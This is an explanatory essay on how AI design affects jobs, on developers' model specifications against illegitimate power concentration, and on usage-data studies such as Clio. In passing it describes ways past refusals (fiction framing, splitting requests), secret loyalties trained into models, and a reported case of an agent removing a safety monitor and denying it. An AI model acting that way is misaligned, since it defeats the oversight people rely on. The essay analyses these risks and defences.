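Acemoglu and colleagues think the market neglects pro-worker tools because buyers and developers both have reasons to prefer replacement. Suppose a product brings in $100 million, of which skilled staff get $60 million and shareholders $40 million. A machine that makes the staff easier to replace might cut the total to $90 million but raise the shareholders' share to $60 million. Shareholders would want the machine even though it is less productive, and developers build what such buyers want. The three economists also blame an ideology in computer science, visible in OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They concede that their evidence of neglect is anecdotal.

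### What a developer can change

Developers influence what agents do alone through their choice of training and tests. A typical benchmark counts the tasks that an agent finishes without help. A developer could instead measure how much better a person does with the agent than without it. Training on that score would reward an agent for pointing out the one doubtful invoice in a batch, even if it left the decision to the accountant.

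How often an agent stops for approval also affects how many people are needed. Suppose an insurer receives 15 claims an hour and employs 15 clerks at $40 an hour, each of whom takes an hour to process a claim. An agent can process a claim for $2. If it stops five times for approval and each stop takes a clerk four minutes, a claim costs $15.33 and the insurer needs five clerks. If it stops once, a claim costs $4.67 and the insurer needs one clerk. The number of stops determines whether the insurer keeps one clerk or five, but at least ten jobs are lost in both cases unless the number of claims grows.

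Developers are under pressure to remove these stops. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for a person. Frequent stops also may not give people much control. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people may pay less attention to repeated approval requests, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

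In the MIT study *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) suggest borrowing methods from jobs in which people already supervise machines. Aviation researchers can measure an operator's mental load and understanding of the current situation, and a developer could test an interface with both measures. Airport security adds random extra screenings, which keep staff attentive. An insurer could similarly ask clerks to work through a few claims from scratch.

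Pricing gives the developer a stake in the outcome. If it charges $50 a month for each clerk who uses the product, it loses revenue whenever the insurer cuts clerks, but if it charges for each claim settled without a clerk, it earns more as the product replaces clerks. Price also affects whether the customer replaces people. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that companies hand work to AI when it costs less than a person, not as soon as a demonstration shows it can do the job.

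### Two tutors built on one model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) reports the clearest experiment on design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school, randomly assigning classes to practice with ordinary materials, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or an AI tutor. Both AI tools used GPT-4, but the researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

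In practice sessions, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI. Many of the plain chatbot's users had asked it for the answers.

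The experiment covered only four sessions at one school, and the tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways. The chatbot got only about half the problems right, so wrong answers, rather than the lack of hints, may have caused some of the damage. Students who used the tutor learned no more than students without AI, so it only prevented harm. Still, giving the same model different instructions removed a 17% loss, and a developer that measured only practice scores would have thought both products were successes.

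In the best-known workplace study, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced AI that suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, with most of the gain among the less experienced, as Dion Hinchcliffe reports in Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026). When the software failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, which suggests that they had learned from it. That is the opposite of what happened to the students with the plain chatbot, probably because the agents still had to deal with the customer themselves. The study can't confirm this explanation, because it compared having the assistant with not having one and didn't test another design.

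Access to an AI assistant may change little by itself. Hinchcliffe also describes a randomized experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organizations. People who used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no wider change in how people divided their work between tasks.

A narrower tool had a bigger effect on some delivery workers in China. Couriers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that turned speech into text and text into speech, taking over the one task that had kept these couriers from using their skills. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then outperformed the others, probably because they had more experience.

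### What has happened to jobs so far

In March 2026 economists at Anthropic measured each occupation's exposure to AI by estimating how much of its work people were already doing with Claude, counting automated uses fully and assisted uses at half weight. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen detectably faster among the most exposed quarter of US workers than among workers with no exposure. The method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% from its 2022 level, a drop that was only just statistically significant. There was no such drop among workers over 25. The economists also cited a study by another team, led by Brynjolfsson, which found that employment among young workers in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mostly because employers hired fewer of them.

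AI may not be the main cause of the decline. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites research led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that conditions for entry-level applicants in exposed jobs began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank's team blames higher interest rates and cuts at large technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. These factors explain the early part of the decline better than the later part. In Anthropic's data, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs appears only in 2024.

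For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. One cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its rules. Because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, the results are a weak guide to the whole economy, but they show how a company can need fewer people without a layoff that would appear in unemployment figures.

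Anthropic's staff may be an early example of the same change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

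The MIT study, published in April, is more reassuring. Armstrong and Shah examined more than 20 companies, mainly in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising the AI that did them, and the companies had made no significant layoffs. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and concluded that employers, and even the designers of the tools, have a lot of discretion over that effect. Google partly funded the work, but the bigger limitation is timing, because the companies had only begun to discuss agents near the end of the research. Most were also large, established firms that change slowly. Armstrong and Shah say their results cannot be used to predict the next three years.

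### How customers and rivals can undo a design

Customers can use an assistive product for purposes its designers didn't intend. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI tool that guides cleaners through their tasks and uses a camera to check the results. They suspect that its technology differs little from that of Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The main difference is the tool's purpose, and they can't say whether employers will eventually use the Companion to control cleaners too. Companies can also bypass the developer's interface by connecting their own software to a model. In 2025, 77% of such use of Claude followed automation patterns, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025).

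But many customers don't redesign what they buy. Armstrong and Shah found that companies built fewer of their own AI tools over time and bought more ready-made ones. Companies can still customize ready-made tools, but the seller's design matters more as they buy more of them.

Competition from rival developers is a bigger problem for the insurer's clerks. If a developer's agent stops five times, each claim costs the insurer $15.33, against $4.67 with a rival, and the developer will lose the customer unless the extra stops prevent expensive mistakes. A school, by contrast, wants students who can pass an exam without AI. So a developer can afford a design that keeps people capable when the buyer benefits from their skills.

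Employers often do benefit, but later. Neely describes a company that decided it no longer needed junior analysts because its executives could query databases with AI. Junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries, so the company may eventually run out of senior analysts. It could hire them from companies that still train beginners. Brynjolfsson points out that a company that trains workers may get only a fraction of the benefit, because the workers can take their skills to a competitor. A better product can't remove the temptation to let other companies do the training, which is another collective-action problem.

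A tax would at least apply to every seller. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, partly because tax systems favor automated labor over human labor. At the 10% rate they use as an example, the insurer's $2 agent would cost $2.20, still far less than the $40 clerk. They would also exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, which probably includes most of the AI that replaces office workers. The proposal is therefore better suited to raising revenue than to changing how companies use AI.

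In the database example, the AI augmented the executives and replaced the juniors, so no single label could have been right for both groups. Even an assistant that helps everyone who uses it can reduce employment. If 100 support agents each resolve 15% more problems, 87 can do the same work. All 100 keep their jobs only if the number of problems also rises by 15%, perhaps because cheaper support lets the company offer more of it. A designer can influence how skilled and interesting the remaining jobs are, but has much less influence over demand.

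### An experiment that would separate the views

A developer could test these objections by randomly giving 200 similar insurers one of two claims agents. One would finish claims alone wherever possible, while the other would leave the difficult judgments to clerks and explain its reasoning. The developer would need to randomize companies rather than individual employees, because a tool that helps one employee can eliminate a colleague's job. After two years, researchers would compare staff numbers, junior hiring and pay, and test how well clerks judge claims without AI.

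If design matters, insurers with the second agent should still have more clerks, or at least more capable ones. If customers can easily undo the design, many of those insurers will have automated the approvals. If rivals undo it, many will have switched to another product. And if helping each clerk lets insurers employ fewer of them, both groups will have cut staff by similar amounts, however much the remaining clerks have learned.

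## Can rules for model behavior limit power concentration and protect independent thinking?

A customer such as an insurer can undo the design of a claims agent by automating the approvals or switching to a rival, but it is harder to undo a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. A *model specification* is a document in which a developer sets out what its models should refuse and how they should treat people. Developers use these documents in training and often publish them. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both companies use these documents to address problems close to two on DeepMind's list of structural risks: AI that helps someone hold power illegitimately, and AI that does people's thinking for them.

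### From a written rule to a refusal

Suppose a governor who is losing in the polls wants to postpone an election without legal authority, and an aide asks an AI model to draft the plan. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). At the top are root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override. Below them are OpenAI's system instructions, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. At the bottom are guidelines, which the model can drop if the context suggests the user would want it to. The aide is a user, so a refusal holds only if a rule covers the request and ranks above the user level. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this order is fundamentally unchanged in the latest version, from October 29, 2026.

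The developer then trains the model to apply the rule without looking it up. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes one method. A model received a request and the relevant rules, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also had the rules, scored the results. The researchers trained the first model on the best answers, with the rules removed from the prompt so that it would learn to recall them, and then rewarded it for high scores on further attempts. Anthropic's earlier method, *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers based on written principles.

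To test the result, a developer writes prompts for each rule and has people or another model compare the answers with the rule's text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of such tests for OpenAI's Spec. A model that scores well may still help the aide, who may say that the plan is for a novel or ask for it in ten harmless-looking pieces.

### Why seizing power takes many people

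A governor who wants to block an election needs officials to cancel the polling places, police to turn voters away, and people to run the state while the courts object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence spreads power through society, because any of these people can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose a plot needs 200 officers to obey an unlawful order, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all 200 obey is only about 2%. If copies of one AI model replace the officers, nearly all of them will respond to the order in the same way, so the plot has roughly one chance to fail instead of 200. This calculation overstates how likely the officers are to stop the plot, since plotters choose loyal officers and soldiers tend to copy one another. The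 copies' similarity can also help, because if the developer has trained the model to refuse, all 200 copies refuse at once, which soldiers can't be relied on to do.

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone with access to training could build a secret loyalty into a model that others deploy widely. Or a small group could get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. A trained refusal works best against the first route, provided the leader can't retrain the model. It does little against the other two, because the plotters may control the training or have a version without the rule. So Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, protection against tampering and wider access to the most capable systems, and they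 say the rules against assisting coups should apply to government customers too.

### What the two companies tell their models about power

OpenAI opens its Spec with "red-line principles" that apply to all uses of its models. Mowshowitz found them unchanged in the new version. They rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". These principles would cover the governor's plan, though they don't explicitly mention coups or illegitimate power. OpenAI also reserves root-level rules partly for preventing violations of the law.

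Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is more explicit. It makes the same argument as Davidson and colleagues, that power grabs have needed many people to cooperate and that Claude should see itself as one of those who can refuse. Assisting an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments. In smaller cases, Claude is to weigh whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person seeking power accountable, and whether that person is acting openly.

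The two approaches differ most when the law itself permits an abuse of power. If the governor's allies in the legislature first pass an emergency act allowing the postponement, a rule against breaking the law no longer applies, and OpenAI's model would have to rely on the red line about civic participation. Anthropic tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on whether the law requires them. That protects better against a leader who rewrites the law, but the model has to make a political judgment, which it may get wrong. New York called off its primary election on September 11, 2001 and held it two weeks later, and a model that refused to help with that would have been obstructing legitimate officials.

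OpenAI gives this worry as a reason for its chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is the legitimacy argument again, made by a developer that has accepted the need for some rules.

Claude's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out this instruction as the most striking part of the document. But Anthropic's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, lists not undermining human oversight of AI first among Claude's priorities. Anthropic reconciles the two by having Claude object without sabotage, deception or resistance to being shut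 down. It also wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. A human officer who refuses an unlawful order can warn a judge or a journalist, but when a model refuses, the leader loses its labor and may still keep the plan secret. The limit on reporting is sensible while nobody can verify a model's judgment, since a model that acts on false suspicions could do serious damage, but it means that an AI's refusal replaces only part of the check that human officers provide.

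Google has published much less about the behavior it wants from its models. In 2025 its nearest equivalent was a short set of policy guidelines for its Gemini app, which mostly covered harmful output such as dangerous instructions and harassment and had no provision on illegitimate power. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

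### One assistant and a billion people

Independent thinking raises a different problem, because answers that are each reasonable could still do harm together. Suppose 1,000 teachers each slant a political subject by about 10 points on some scale, in random directions. The slants mostly cancel, and the average slant across all their students is typically about 0.3 points. If one assistant with a 10-point slant teaches all those students instead, the average is 10 points, even though no individual lesson is more slanted than before. Real teachers share some of their slants because they have read the same textbooks, so the true contrast is smaller.

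An assistant can narrow the range of opinion even if it favors no side. If it gives a billion people the same three arguments on each side of a question, far fewer of them will come across any others. Some will then repeat those arguments in articles and lessons, and developers will train later models on those texts.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested whether an assistant's slant can pass to its users. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set to favor one side. Those who used the assistant argued its side more often and leaned toward that side in a survey afterwards. The study shows that an assistant can influence its users' views, but it covered one topic in one session, so it doesn't measure how much that influence adds up over years.

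Developers face a trade-off. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer pushes people toward one view, while one that adapts to each person's opinions leaves everyone more certain of what they already thought. OpenAI's new Model Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask the model to take a side, but the model should not guess that someone wants agreement. The Spec also lists human agency among its five core values, meaning that the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes an example in which the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

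Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because Claude talks with so many people that small nudges could have an outsized effect on society. As a test for manipulation, it tells Claude that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who wants working code needn't learn to write it, but the Turkish students who asked a chatbot for answers before an exam would probably not have endorsed the result.

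Both companies' rules deal better with slant and flattery than with uniform answers. A model can follow every rule and still give a billion people the same few arguments. A developer could reduce this by training the model to give different users different good arguments, then measuring how much its answers vary across thousands of conversations. Neither company makes such a measure central to its rules.

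### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. It made the same admission a year earlier. Recent events support this. Constantin reports that, the week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. On the day of publication, OpenAI also made the GPT-6 model for free users less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), although flattery was already against the rules.

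Earlier tests suggest gradual improvement. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's best system followed the Spec significantly better than the company's best system had the previous May, though OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside check, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 published statements about behavior, using the developers' own models as judges. Compliance differed by as much as 20 percentage points between developers.

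In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for situations where rules for model behavior fail. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. When OpenAI's models gave sharply different answers, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec, often because its text was ambiguous or contradicted itself.

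These models are all old now, and the tests mostly used single exchanges instead of long tasks. The scores also mean different things for the two structural problems. For independent thinking, the harm depends on the average, so a model that gives a balanced answer 95% of the time provides nearly all of the rule's benefit. For power concentration, a plotter looks for the exceptions. If a model wrongly helps with 1% of attempts, a plotter who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting help at least once. But one lapse yields only a document, and running a state takes sustained obedience, so a serious plotter would look for a trick that works every time or retrain the model.

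### Regulating to a fuzzy specification

Shah and colleagues give one example of how their work might help with structural risks. They say methods for aligning models to "arbitrary training targets" would let governments "regulate models to fuzzy specifications". Most product rules have to be exact, like the ten-minute maximum delay in British car chargers. Nobody can write "do not help anyone entrench power illegitimately" as a line of code, but a developer can train a language model on that sentence and on examples of what it means.

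This is a gain, and law already works with vague standards such as "reasonable care". But a government also needs to check whether a model complies, and vagueness makes that harder. Zhang and colleagues asked three AI models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec, and the three judges agreed only moderately. Suppose a law allows a model to break a rule in at most 5% of test cases, and competent judges disagree on 20% of the cases. Whether the model passes may then depend mostly on who judges it.

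Courts make vague standards workable by deciding hard cases and publishing their reasons, which lawyers then use as a guide. A regulator could do the same for models, and developers could train on the decisions. That would also remedy a weakness in the current Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A case about a governor who is losing an election during a hurricane would teach more than one about a governor who is simply losing.

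A more serious problem is that if the target is "arbitrary", a government can choose a bad one. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, already regulate models to a fuzzy specification. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Better alignment would make those rules easier to enforce too. Because it strengthens whoever writes the target, it can't substitute for good institutions.

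### Who can change the rules or escape them

For now, AI companies write the rules for their own models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on August 18, 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), and reorganized it ten weeks later. The reorganization moved the rule on controlling an action's side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. He spotted it by comparing the two versions, both of which are public. Publishing the rules makes it harder to weaken them quietly, but it would not reveal a secret loyalty that an insider had trained into the model.

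Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make the document difficult to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. He is right about most of it, but the provision on power is supposed to bind Anthropic's own leaders, who can delete it. The company could keep the rest easy to amend and require outside consent before anyone weakens that provision. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* also calls for outside checks. The board reviews content decisions for Meta and knows from experience how much such a body depends on the company's cooperation.

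Specialized versions of a model may not follow the rules at all. Anthropic says that some models it builds for specialized uses don't fully fit the constitution, and the Pentagon's Claude was not the commercial version. People plotting a coup would most need a military or intelligence model, so exempting one would be much more dangerous than exempting a model that sorts invoices. OpenAI applies its red lines to every deployment, but it only encourages business customers to adopt several further principles that it follows in ChatGPT, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behavior.

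Rivals needn't adopt these rules, and anyone with the skill can retrain a model with public weights until it no longer refuses. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a forum post about the February 2025 version, argues that the Spec still matters despite capable open models. That seems right for both power concentration and independent thinking. Most people will keep using a popular assistant without modifying it, so its defaults shape what they read. And if people plotting to seize power have to replace a government's usual AI systems with a retrained one, they must involve engineers and buy computers, which brings back some of the people who could refuse to help.

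### Harm that no single request contains

Suppose a government replaces 5% of its remaining officials with AI every year. The requests it makes of the AI are ordinary, such as writing software to process building permits or drafting replies to taxpayers, and a model that refused them would be useless. After 14 years, fewer than half of the officials are left. The government may never have had bad intent, but its next leader will need the consent of far fewer people than the last one did.

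Under a refusal rule, a model evaluates each request separately. It can recognize the governor's plan, because the harm is visible in the request, but not the gradual loss of people who might have said no, because that harm comes from many requests combined. Newer rules help only a little. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now forbids its model to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. But this rule covers the model's own shortcuts, and a ministry that automates one office at a time isn't getting around any restriction.

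The rule against assisting a coup therefore matters more with every official the government replaces with AI, because preventing a coup depends more on the models' refusal and less on people's. Davidson and colleagues would settle the rules for government AI before the replacement goes far. A legislature could also require human officials in the posts where refusal matters most, such as those who command police or certify elections. Developers cannot impose that requirement, but a developer could refuse to sell fully automated systems for those posts.

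## Can developers' usage data track society-wide effects?

If a ministry gradually replaces its officials with AI, the change shows up only across many conversations, which usually only the developer can see. Measuring how people use AI may therefore be the most useful thing a developer can do about structural risk, and publishing the figures informs people without deciding anything for them. Kulveit and colleagues asked for measurements of disempowerment for similar reasons. However, it is difficult to infer from conversation logs what happened outside the conversations.

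### How Clio turns conversations into categories

A developer can't just publish its logs, because people tell assistants about their illnesses and their employers' finances. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a tool that uses language models to read the conversations so that staff don't have to. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks Claude to match a bakery's March invoices to its bank statement. Clio handles the conversation in these steps:

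1. A model answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the person wants done, and leaves out private details. Here the answer might be "reconcile a small company's accounts".
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
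4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private, which includes details that would identify a 15-person business.
6. Clio sorts thousands of small groups into broader ones for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost less than $50, so cost is a weak reason for a developer not to do this kind of analysis.

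Clio has already found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. This gives some hope that it could detect slow harms, which are also spread over many ordinary requests. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that something isn't happening, isn't useful for finding rare behavior and doesn't show what people do after a conversation ends. The published results also left out business customers and so would have missed the ministry.

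### Sorting conversations into jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses the same kind of analysis to study work. It matches each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The bakery's invoices would count toward bookkeeping. It also sorts conversations into five types of interaction, which it groups into automation and augmentation:

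| Type | What the bookkeeper does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the invoices and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands them over, then asks for corrections | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the accounts with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks how to reconcile accounts | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check finished accounts | Augmentation |

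These labels describe the conversation, not its effect on anyone's job, so the executives whose database queries replaced junior analysts might count as augmented. Conversations are also matched only loosely to occupations. For example, a baker who does their own accounts still counts toward bookkeeping.

In the first report, augmentation made up 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. By August 2025, automation led by 49% to 47%. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had regained the lead in November 2025. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, puts augmentation's share at 52% that month and 53% in February 2026.

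A rising augmentation share on Claude.ai doesn't show that people have stopped handing work over to AI. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) noted that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the programming interface through which companies and tools such as Claude Code connect to the model. Suppose 100 people code on Claude.ai, 60 working alongside the model and 40 handing tasks over. If 20 of those 40 switch to Claude Code, the augmentation share on Claude.ai rises from 60% to 75%, even though the same 40 people are still handing tasks over.

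The share of automation on the interface was 77% in 2025 and had fallen sharply by February 2026. Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, and the index labels each as a distinct task, so the drop doesn't show that companies were automating less. PPC Land attributes the drop to such changes in classification.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because much work now happens in long sessions run by agents. For the new report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. People writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork but wrote one prompt in Claude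 Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when the products used the same class of model. This is some evidence that product design affects how much people delegate, though people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

### Other companies, other categories

OpenAI's economists published *How People Use ChatGPT* with David Deming of Harvard and other academics in September 2025. They too used automated classifiers so that nobody had to read users' messages. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier, and only about 4% concerned programming. On Claude.ai in February 2026, 42% of conversations were personal and 35% involved computer and mathematical tasks. The companies count differently, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. A government that relied on one company's figures would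 get a distorted picture of how its citizens use AI.

The categories don't match either, so the two sets of figures can't be added together. OpenAI's team sorted messages into "asking" for information or advice (49%), "doing", in which the model produces something (40%), and "expressing" (11%). Drafting a report with an assistant over five rounds of revision would count as augmentation under Anthropic's scheme but mostly as "doing" under OpenAI's.

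In a 2025 study of 200,000 Copilot conversations, Microsoft researchers used a third scheme, recording what the user was trying to accomplish separately from what the AI did. In 40% of conversations, the two had no work activities in common. For example, a user may be trying to fix a printer while the AI is teaching them how. The researchers warned against inferring job losses from their figures, because the data didn't include how businesses responded.

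### Counting disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to using these tools on a structural risk. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and two Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell them the land is scrub, pressure them into ranking economic need above nature, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their view.

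A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each of these harms. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe category, at 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The researchers pointed out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe cases involving values or actions were rarer, but each type still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared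 with less than 1% in software development. In one pattern, the assistant wrote out romantic messages in full and users appeared to send them.

Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,100 conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of people's ratings, but on a four-level scale a moderate case could still be rated severe. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which lowers the estimate.

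Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains on such ratings risks rewarding disempowering responses, much as Facebook's ranking rewarded angry comments. The researchers found that even a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. They acknowledged that some people may simply want to defer to the AI.

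In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers couldn't say whether the models caused the increase. The kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. A developer, unlike outside researchers, could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to the old or new model for a few weeks.

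The study covers only a small part of gradual disempowerment. Its definition excludes lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values, so the utilities' loss of engineers would probably not count. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't track whether one person grew more dependent over a year. They connect the study to the larger argument by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the AI's judgments replace those of its users, a growing share of the economy's output will reflect values that nobody on the team holds.

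Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or at most about 25 conversations in the sample, users asked whom or what to vote for. They more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. A slant in those answers could influence many more votes than direct advice does, but counting requests doesn't measure slant.

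### What a rise in automation would tell us

Suppose a developer reports that the automated share of bookkeeping conversations rose from 40% to 60% in a year. Last year Claude did the whole task in 400 of 1,000 conversations a day. If the same bookkeepers now delegate more, it may do so in 600 of 1,000. But perhaps 500 small-business owners who never employed a bookkeeper now ask Claude to do their books each day, which brings the total to 900 of 1,500. The share is 60% in both cases, but in the second, bookkeepers use Claude just as they did before. A developer could distinguish the two cases fairly well by tracking user accounts that already existed a year ago.

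The usage data couldn't show how employers responded. Suppose bookkeepers really are handing over more work, and the country's 100,000 bookkeepers now need a quarter less time per client. With the same number of clients, employers need only 75,000 of them. If cheaper bookkeeping attracts a third more clients, employers need all 100,000. Employers may also stop hiring without dismissing anyone. If 4% of bookkeepers then leave the occupation each year, the number falls to 75,000 in about seven years, while the automated share could stay at 60% throughout.

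Wages, too, could rise or fall, depending on whether Claude makes bookkeepers' expertise more valuable or easier to replace. The developer's figure does provide an early warning that someone should start watching bookkeepers' hiring and pay.

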